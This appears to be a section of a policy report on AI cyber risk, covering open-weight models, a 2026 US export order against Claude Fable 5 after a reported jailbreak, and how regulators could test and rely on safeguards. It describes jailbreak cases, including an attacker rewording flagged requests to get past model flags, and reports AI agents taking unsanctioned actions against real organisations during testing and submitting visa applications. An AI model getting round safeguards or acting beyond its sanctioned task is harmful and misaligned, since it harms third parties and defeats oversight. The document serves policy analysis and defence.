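
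### Does the lag make safeguards pointless?

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren wants governments to prepare for a time when everyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and to focus on securing networks instead of mandating strict safeguards or banning exports.

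Uren's main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS found that he often gave the models only vague instructions and let them work out the rest. He said he had permission to test the targets. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past the flags by rewording the requests. Uren argues that the man could now do the same with an open model on his own machine.

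Open-weight release makes safeguards pointless only if attackers can do most of what they want with a model that is several months old. That seems true for ordinary break-ins. The companies in the example were breached using models from late 2025, and open models have since passed that level. The argument is less convincing for the most dangerous work. In July, the best closed models could write complete exploits for half of ExploitBench's flaws, while the best open model could write none. In December, only closed models had completed Zero Energy.

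Uren must also assume that companies will keep publishing the weights of their strongest models. By late July Uren doubted they would, because the US government was threatening sanctions on Chinese AI companies and Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions. Z.ai and Moonshot have both published stronger models since then, so the assumption has held so far, but it depends on decisions by a few companies and two governments.

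Finally, attackers have to switch from hosted models to open ones. The man in Addis Ababa and the groups that Anthropic caught in 2025 and 2026 all used hosted models even though open ones existed. Hosted models were better and easier to use, and their hosts could see what these people were doing. Stricter safeguards may push more attackers to open models, where nobody will see them.

Open models also help defenders when safeguards block their requests. In its July investigation, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, cites this case to argue that restrictions delay determined attackers at best and can leave defenders worse off. He treats the delay as a small benefit, but its value depends on how defenders use the time.

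### Or does it buy time to repair software?

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the strongest closed models can look for flaws before attackers have an open model that can find them. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software in its early months, before GLM-5.3 appeared.

Suppose a defender finds the router flaw in the month a strong closed model comes out. The maker releases a fix one month later, and half of the owners have installed it three months after that. If an equally strong open model comes out in the fifth month, slightly fewer than half of the routers are still vulnerable. All of them would have been vulnerable if it had come out with the closed model. Out of 10,000 routers, the delay has protected more than 5,000, but an attacker still has thousands of targets.

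The example is optimistic because it requires the defender to find the same flaws that attackers will find later, someone to write, test and distribute the fix, and owners to install it. It also requires the closed model's safeguards to hold in the meantime. Expert teams have broken OpenAI's safeguards within hours, so the time gained mostly protects against less skilled attackers.

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament and colleagues tested how much this helps a weaker model, GLM-5.3. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before most users receive them in an update, and the researchers gave the model only the information that was public when each version came out. It produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 in computing each and within 48 hours. Preparing the experiment cost more than $100,000,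 much of which a real attacker would also have to spend. For the most recent versions, the model also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

An open model that would never have found a flaw may therefore be able to exploit it once a fix is published. For those flaws, the lag shrinks from months to the time between the fix's publication and its installation. This doesn't yet work on everything, as similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but a router may go months before its owner installs an update.

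By late October, the people doing the repairs were visibly under strain. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaws that people had begun to call "Black October", and cites reports of overworked emergency responders. Lambert takes this as a sign that the system is working, since more people and money are going into repairs. One would expect a burst of disclosures if defenders were using their head start, but it also gives attackers a long list of flaws to try on anyone who hasn't updated.

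People whose software updates itself gain the most from the extra months. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI considers that overstated, arguing that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

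## The June 2026 US export order on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government treated a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 as a reason to impose an export control. It did so even though no developer promises that its safeguards stop every jailbreak and weaker models can soon do much of what a jailbroken one can. The order stayed in force for 18 days. It was the first time the government had treated access to a hosted AI model as an export.

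### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5 for a small group of partners. The government had tested Fable 5 before the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had also approved the release, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause. Both accounts could be true, because Anthropic was dealing with several parts of the government at once, including the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

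Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies warned the government. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

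At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic would need a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches. US export rules count almost anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident as a foreign person, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's staff.

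Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans, and left its other models running.

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not explain what evidence he had. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and that recalling models on this basis would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

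### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic obtained the Amazon report and repeated the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. Based on those results, the jailbreak would get the lowest rating on the severity scale Anthropic later drafted.

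Anthropic had also shown the paper privately to Katie Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In her Luta Security essay, she explained that the flaws in the test code were either publicly known or planted by the researchers. She read the requests as ordinary defensive ones, like those programmers make when they fix software and check the fix. She thought Fable 5 had done what a defender would want and that nobody had broken a safeguard worth having.

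Many of her colleagues agreed. On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. More than 80 security executives and experts had signed by Monday, and the number later passed 100. SC Media reports that the signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that reviewing code for security problems should not count as an offensive capability.

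The signatories knew from daily work what other models could already do, so their letter is good evidence on that point. It is weaker evidence about this jailbreak, because most of them had not read the Amazon paper. A defensive request can also produce an answer that helps an attacker, because a model has to find a flaw before repairing it.

Officials also had some reason to look beyond the few flaws in the report. The underlying model was very good at writing exploits with its safeguards off. If outsiders could get past part of the safeguards within three days, others might get further with more time. But the Amazon technique reached only the safety margin, so it showed very little about how well the safeguards blocked exploit writing.

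If a jailbreak alone was enough to justify an export order, GPT-5.5 was a stronger candidate than Claude Fable 5. The British AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April, but the June order did not cover that model.

This inconsistency made people suspicious of the government's motives. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some AI exports may need restricting, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its reasons for the order. Public evidence does not establish whether that hostility motivated the order. Officials could have answered much of the criticism by publishing even a short technical finding.

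### The repair and the return

Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day, first online and then, from 15 June, in person at the Commerce Department. The government changed course in two steps.

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that he had found appropriate safeguards in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. More than 100 US institutions no longer needed a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and kept the right to adjust the requirements if circumstances changed.

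The model with fewer safeguards became available again first. Officials relied on who the users were, much as License Exception ACE does. They treated a listed institution's foreign staff as part of the institution.

The government also seems to have worried about more than jailbreaks. The partners who had Mythos 5 before the order didn't need to jailbreak it to do security work. Semafor reports that the government was concerned that some of Anthropic's partners had close links to China, reportedly referring to a South Korean telecoms company. If so, a better classifier on Fable 5 would not have addressed that concern, though a list of approved institutions could.

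The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier and had reviewed the evidence with Amazon. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also wrongly blocks more requests. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

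According to Anthropic, the department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged both the old and new safeguards to be very strong. If so, the department stopped the model because of a weakness in safeguards that its testers rated highly. Safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap, but such a gap is an odd reason for a worldwide ban.

Moussouris correctly predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour in the Amazon report would weaken the model for defence. She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix it, which was at least partly wrong, because the reported technique now almost always fails. But the model still has the skill, and Anthropic's 99% figure covers only one way of asking for it, so someone who finds a different way may get the same help.

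### The legal basis of the letter

Lutnick's letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company, privately and in writing, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, where they name specific customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). No one had used one on this scale before.

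Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. The first lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the second power before.

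The power over military intelligence fits the order badly because it concerns a short list of countries, while the order applied equally to a programmer in Toronto and an officer in Beijing. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking ability gives the underlying fear a factual basis, but they find it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose.

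The act sets out an interagency and public notice process for controlling emerging technology. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first.

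It's also unclear what the department was controlling. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, but Lutnick didn't identify any other item for which Fable 5 was needed. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of some AI models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

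Even a valid power to control a model's export matters only if something has been exported. Export ordinarily means sending or taking an item out of the country. A deemed export happens inside the country, when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, such as the Indian engineer in Seattle.

Suppose the programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code. The model runs on the host's servers, which send only its answer back across the border. The programmer never receives the weights, the source code or a description of the model's design. A foreign student using Fable 5 in Ohio also learns nothing from the exchange about how to build or run it. It is hard to say what the host has "released" to either of them.

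Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes this argument at length. It relies partly on a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

BIS had already said much the same about cloud computing:

- BIS (2009) considered companies that rent out computing power. It concluded that the service was not subject to the export rules, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The provider doesn't have to ask about a customer's nationality either, according to a passage quoted by TIMEWELL in an analysis of remote access.
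- In 2011 BIS turned to the foreign technicians who work for such a provider. It found no deemed export there, Burns (2013) explains, because the provider is not the exporter of its customers' data.
- In November 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security was asked about online shops where customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it. It reaffirmed its earlier position.

Under these opinions, a provider doesn't have to police its customers, but it remains responsible for what it actually knows about them (DeButts 2014). BIS wrote the opinions about storage, computing power and ordinary programs, years before anyone could rent a model that writes exploits. Still, the reasoning depends on what the user receives, and a Fable 5 user receives no more of the program than a customer of those online shops did.

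The 2009 opinion also helps explain why the shutdown was so broad. BIS had told the industry that it did not have to ask where its customers came from. When the department issued its order 17 years later, a host without that information could not comply by cutting off only some customers.

The order had a stronger legal basis as applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers. Someone who works directly with the weights has the technology itself, so giving them access is probably a release. A narrower letter could have covered those employees, or the transfer of weights abroad, without restricting the programmer in Toronto.

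### The replies from distillation and from answers

Commerce could reply that a foreign company allowed to query the model can in effect receive it over time by collecting enough of its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies copy Claude's abilities this way.

The Harvard essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Object code is translated from the source code that programmers write, and an engineer can sometimes recover the source from it with a lot of work. The deemed export rule nevertheless covers source code but not object code. The essay argues that if the chance of laborious extraction doesn't turn object code into a release, it shouldn't do so for a model's answers.

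The distillation argument also doesn't adequately support the order. Copying on the scale that Anthropic alleged against Alibaba might justify a limit on bulk collection, which a host can watch for, but it hardly justifies forbidding a person to ask a single question. The Amazon report, which prompted the order, had nothing to do with distillation.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested a different theory, that some of the model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he was more sympathetic to the government than most lawyers, calling its authority "plausible" but the facts "murky".

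Under this theory, the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software could cover some of the model's answers. Technology for developing such software has been on the US control list since the 2021 rule. If Fable 5 explained to a user in Moscow how an overlong username defeats a router's randomized memory addresses, its host may well have sent controlled technology to Russia, as a human researcher would have by emailing the same explanation, and that answer could need a licence. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers, and nearly everything Fable 5 writes is unrelated to any item on the list.

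Anthropic had another possible defence, since the export rules don't apply to software that its owner has already distributed widely. The Harvard essay considers this plausible. The defence is hard to reconcile with the main argument, though, because Anthropic would be claiming both that its users have received nothing and that it has distributed the model to all of them.

Much of the difficulty comes from applying export law to a continuous service. The law was built for an identifiable item that passes from one party to another, as Tech Policy Press observes, but anyone can call a hosted model from anywhere at any time.

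### The law since the order

No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada who had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that every company building on American AI still "faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

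Congress could settle part of the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee. The Lobby's tracking page for the bill, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists the Senate vote as pending.

Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today, since Congress would otherwise not need to grant it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about existing powers. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Sen. McCormick, 2025), the Senate sponsors' announcement, says only that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address" remote access. Even if the bill passed, BIS would still have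 to establish that a model is an item under its control to justify an order like Lutnick's.

BIS issued a rule on remote access in November 2026, but it applies to chips. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to firms headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without overturning it. The licence requirement still applies to exporting the chips, not to the customer's remote access.

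Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the same rule formally removed the control-list entry for AI model weights. The weights are the part of a hosted model whose transfer abroad would most clearly be an export. Within six months, the United States has gone from an order against using a model in Toronto to export rules with no entry specifically for model weights.

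### A faster control than in 2015, and a broader one

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide in one evening, whereas customers would have kept working copies of an exploit kit even if the Commerce Department had stopped new sales. Anthropic then changed the safeguards once, on its own servers, and every user had the new version on the day access returned. The Wassenaar members, by contrast, took four years to narrow their 2013 text, and the American version took effect only in 2022.

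This supports the argument that hosted models differ from shipped tools, but it applies only to the hosted model. Kimi K2.7, which could do everything described in the Amazon report, stayed available for download throughout.

The speed of the fix also didn't depend on export law. Anthropic could have retrained the classifier after a call from Amazon, and meanwhile sent more security requests to Opus 4.8 and left Fable 5 running for everyone else. The order may have made the company work faster, and a Commerce spokesman was proud that his department had dealt with its concerns in two weeks. But officials used a power that could only stop Fable 5 entirely, even though Anthropic was able to make narrower changes.

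The order largely affected the people critics had worried about in 2015. The Indian and German engineers in Seattle would have lost access because of their nationality, just as they would have needed licences under the 2015 proposal. In some ways the order went further. The 2015 proposal exempted Canada, while the order cut off Legion's Canadian staff. In 2015 BIS also asked for comments, and researchers stopped the rule before it hurt anyone. In 2026 the letter itself was the first notice, and the researcher in Ohio, an American whom the order didn't cover, lost the model along with everyone else.

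It is harder to say how much the order hurt defenders. If weaker models could do the work in the Amazon report, the order looks pointless, but some of the complaints about it also look exaggerated, because defenders could still use those models for that work in June. The serious loss was access to Mythos 5, which was better at writing exploits than those models. The listed American institutions were without it for two weeks. Foreign partners waited longer, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore their access.

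The order may have done more lasting damage to trust in American suppliers. European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, expects foreign customers to look for less erratic suppliers and notes that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open model. He accepts that AI hacking poses real risks, but thinks the government overstated how much these models added to those risks and that the ban did nothing to reduce them. If a foreign bank switches to a downloaded Chinese model to avoid the next order, its use of the model is no longer subject to any host's classifiers, monitoring or bans.

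## Whether regulators can rely on a developer's safeguards

In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped Claude Fable 5 because of a gap in its safeguards, which the department's own testers rated highly. Officials had no agreed way to decide whether the gap was serious enough to justify stopping the model. Anthropic wrote afterwards that governments have no shared standard for when to act on a jailbreak. Premise 6 is that a government can verify safeguards and rely on them. How much it has to verify depends on the role the law gives those safeguards.

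### Three roles for safeguards in law

A government could decide that developers' safeguards already prevent enough misuse of hosted models, and leave those models out of its export rules. It would need good evidence about the industry as a whole and a way to notice if things got worse. But it would have no power over a single careless company unless it imposed the control it had decided against.

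Safeguards could instead be a condition of a licence or a release. A developer might get permission to serve foreign customers as long as its classifiers pass a set test. The regulator would have to write the test, run it on every new model and decide quickly, because defenders are waiting for the model too, but it could suspend the permission if the safeguards got worse.

A law could also require every developer of a sufficiently capable model to have adequate safeguards, with or without a licence. The European Union's AI Act comes close to this. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but no official has to approve a model before release. A regulator enforcing such a duty needs the power to inspect records and impose fines, and enough technical staff to argue about whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. This approach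 doesn't delay releases, but the regulator may learn that a safeguard was poor only after an attacker has found out.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Under the order, several agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

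The benchmark measures what a model can do, not how well its safeguards keep people from using those capabilities. Testers measuring capability usually switch the safeguards off, in which case Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should get the same score because they have the same weights. Officials could use the benchmark to learn which models need strong safeguards, but it wouldn't show them whether those safeguards are in place. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order gives no specifics on safety testing.

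The agencies may have added such specifics later, but outsiders can't check. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, but that the White House declined to disclose its contents or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that even the list of models it covers was unclear.

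The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The think tank is a firm critic of the administration, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company would have answered the same request in May. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best model overnight, so it was not in a good position to refuse.

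If that reading is right, the United States already has something like a release condition, but no published test for meeting it. So developers can't tell which safeguards would satisfy officials, and the public doesn't know whether officials looked at safeguards at all.

### A measurable standard

A standard for cyber safeguards would need to measure at least how many harmful requests get through and how much defensive work the safeguards block. It would need both because a developer could satisfy the first alone by blocking every request, and the second alone by blocking none.

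If testers send 300 independent, ordinary harmful requests and the host blocks all of them, the testers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar requests would get through, because a 1% failure rate would produce 300 blocks in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This estimate doesn't apply to attackers, who keep changing the wording until something works, and a universal jailbreak can raise the failure rate from 1% to nearly 100% in an afternoon. A useful standard would therefore also require that experts find no universal jailbreak after a set amount of effort, such as five specialists working for a month with full knowledge of the design.

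No government has published a standard like this for cyber safeguards. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates individual jailbreaks, so an official could use it to judge how serious a new jailbreak is, but not whether a model's safeguards are good enough for the model to be released. A regulator could test Fable 5 against Anthropic's published list of what to block, but Anthropic wrote that list and can change it.

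If officials publish the requests they use to test safeguards, developers can train their classifiers to pass them, but if everything is classified, nobody can challenge a bad test. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the attack benchmarks classified while publishing a screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether they face a review. That's sensible, but developers also need to know roughly what passing requires.

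### A tester independent of the developer

The US government already has a testing centre, CAISI, in the Commerce Department. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release, and cybersecurity is one of its main subjects. It has also tested safeguards, including Fable 5's.

The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, doesn't depend on developers for its budget, but its independence from politicians is less certain. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre's staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office. This matters because many people suspected in June that officials had a grudge against Anthropic. Foreign customers and rival developers have less reason to trust a positive test result if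 they think the White House influenced it.

Britain's AISI has the best public record of breaking cyber safeguards, but it too depends on developers' consent. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get the two companies' new models to test. It was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month. By December the institute had published tests of OpenAI's newest models, so OpenAI at least did not withhold access for long. However, those tests measured hacking ability with the safeguards off. Conner adds that outsiders do not know whether the unpublished American framework restricts sharing models with foreign governments.

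Developers have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

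Such evaluators could check cyber safeguards far better than an outsider, because someone inside the company can compare what the classifiers flagged with what they missed. Anthropic likens its METR visitors to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't end the examiners' visit, and it doesn't negotiate what they may look at.

The other new source of testers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls have to cover cybersecurity risks, and companies should ensure their models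 don't hack systems in unintended ways. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty.

The companies have since agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls |
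| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and they will start a month before the companies' own minimum standards are due. AI auditors also have no common rules to apply, so one could truthfully report that a company's controls work as intended even if the company designed them to do very little. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors apply common accounting rules, and in the United States a public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies.

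The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a different kind of assessor for the June order. It objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It would bring in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and take no money from the developers they would assess. Agencies would still make the final decision. This would make each review longer. The proposal concerns capability assessments, but the same centres could test safeguards if asked.

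### Safeguards that change after approval

An official who approves a router's lock-out screen can expect it to be the same three months later, but a model's host may have retrained its classifiers twice by then. A rule that froze the approved version would stop the host from repairing jailbreaks. Requiring a full new review for every change would delay each repair by weeks, and attackers could use the jailbreak in the meantime.

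A better rule might let the host change its safeguards immediately but require it to tell the regulator, which would keep testing the live service. Hosting makes this possible because the regulator can open ordinary accounts and send new test requests every month. If it sent 300 harmful requests a month, it would expect about three to get through at a 1% failure rate and 15 at a 5% rate, so it would soon notice if the host had loosened its classifiers. The regulator would have to disguise its accounts well so that the host couldn't apply stricter safeguards only to them. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised an emissions test and reduced its cars' pollution only during the test.

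No American rule does this for cyber safeguards. The June order describes access before release. Anthropic has promised to give government partners early access to its safeguards as well as its models, and to share new safeguards for independent testing after significant jailbreaks. Those promises cover most of what a regulator would want, but they apply only to Anthropic, which could choose to stop keeping them.

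California has a weaker binding rule, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish any material change to it within 30 days, with their reasons. A company could retrain a classifier to allow much more without changing that framework. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements the law to matter in the rest of the United States and abroad.

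### Reporting failures

A regulator that relies on safeguards needs to know when they fail, even if nobody has been hurt yet. Anthropic has pledged to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to send them its threat reports before publication. SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. But most of the law's definition covers actual injury or catastrophe, so a developer wouldn't have to report a universal cyber jailbreak that testers found before criminals did.

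The federal government's new AI task force has also told developers to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The directive followed an episode in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force is concerned with models that misbehave on their own, so a developer could reasonably read the directive as not covering a customer who talks a model into writing an exploit.

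A reporting duty also has to be safe to obey. Amazon's report about Fable 5 led to a worldwide shutdown within days. Developers who expect that response have a reason to search less thoroughly for jailbreaks or to understate what they find. A published scale of responses, with shutdown reserved for the worst cases, would give them less reason to hide their findings.

### An appeal for users wrongly refused

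When a classifier blocks a penetration tester's request, the tester can reword it, apply for trusted access or try another developer. The tester has no right of appeal equivalent to the one companies have within the Commerce Department when BIS refuses them an export licence.

Nobody could hold a hearing for every blocked request, so a workable appeals process would cover accounts and types of work instead of individual requests. It would also need a very fast route for someone defending against an attack in progress. A regulator could also publish how often each model refuses a fixed set of defensive tasks, which would help every user, including those who never complain. If developers worry that explaining a refusal teaches attackers how to avoid the next one, they could let a person review the case without describing the classifier.

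The June order tells officials to help defenders such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate, but this provision doesn't give a hospital any way to challenge a refusal. The government also hasn't published criteria for "trusted partners", so a company that isn't chosen can't show that it should have been. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write such criteria, based on what an organisation does. The Center for American Progress asks for judicial review of government restrictions on models, which would have helped Anthropic in June but wouldn't help the penetration tester.

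### The bills in Congress

None of the pending federal bills had become law by early December. Tech Policy Press reports that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, and that the AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents reported to it.

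Three other proposals would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They give safeguards different legal roles. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator could make good safeguards a condition of approval. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

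The main provisions of these bills concern dangerous models in general. A regulator with such powers could write a standard for cyber safeguards, but it would still have to work out what to measure. By the time the SAFE AI Act's evaluators were in place, open-weight models would probably have surpassed today's hosted ones. For now, premise 6 holds only in part. The government can find out a good deal about a cooperative developer's safeguards, but it can't require an uncooperative one to submit to tests or keep tested safeguards in place.

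### Objections to relying on safeguards

Companies set their own safeguards and can loosen them when customers complain or a rival's model refuses less often. Anthropic already defines part of what Fable 5 blocks by what other models can do, and it dropped its data retention rule for many businesses within months. It didn't need an official's approval for either decision, though neither was necessarily wrong. This is a strong objection to treating safeguards as a reason to have no control. It is much weaker against making safeguards a licence condition or a legal duty, because the law would then set a minimum that competition couldn't lower. But Moussouris thinks fear of the government makes companies block too much, so a minimum without a limit on wrongful refusals could make things worse for defenders.

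Safeguards also apply to customers, not to the developer or its testers. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers deliberately turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. AISI found no evidence of real harm. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic agents that broke into companies from internal environments. A government therefore needs separate rules for internal testing, which the accord's language on unintended hacking begins to address. These incidents provide little evidence about whether safeguards restrain customers.

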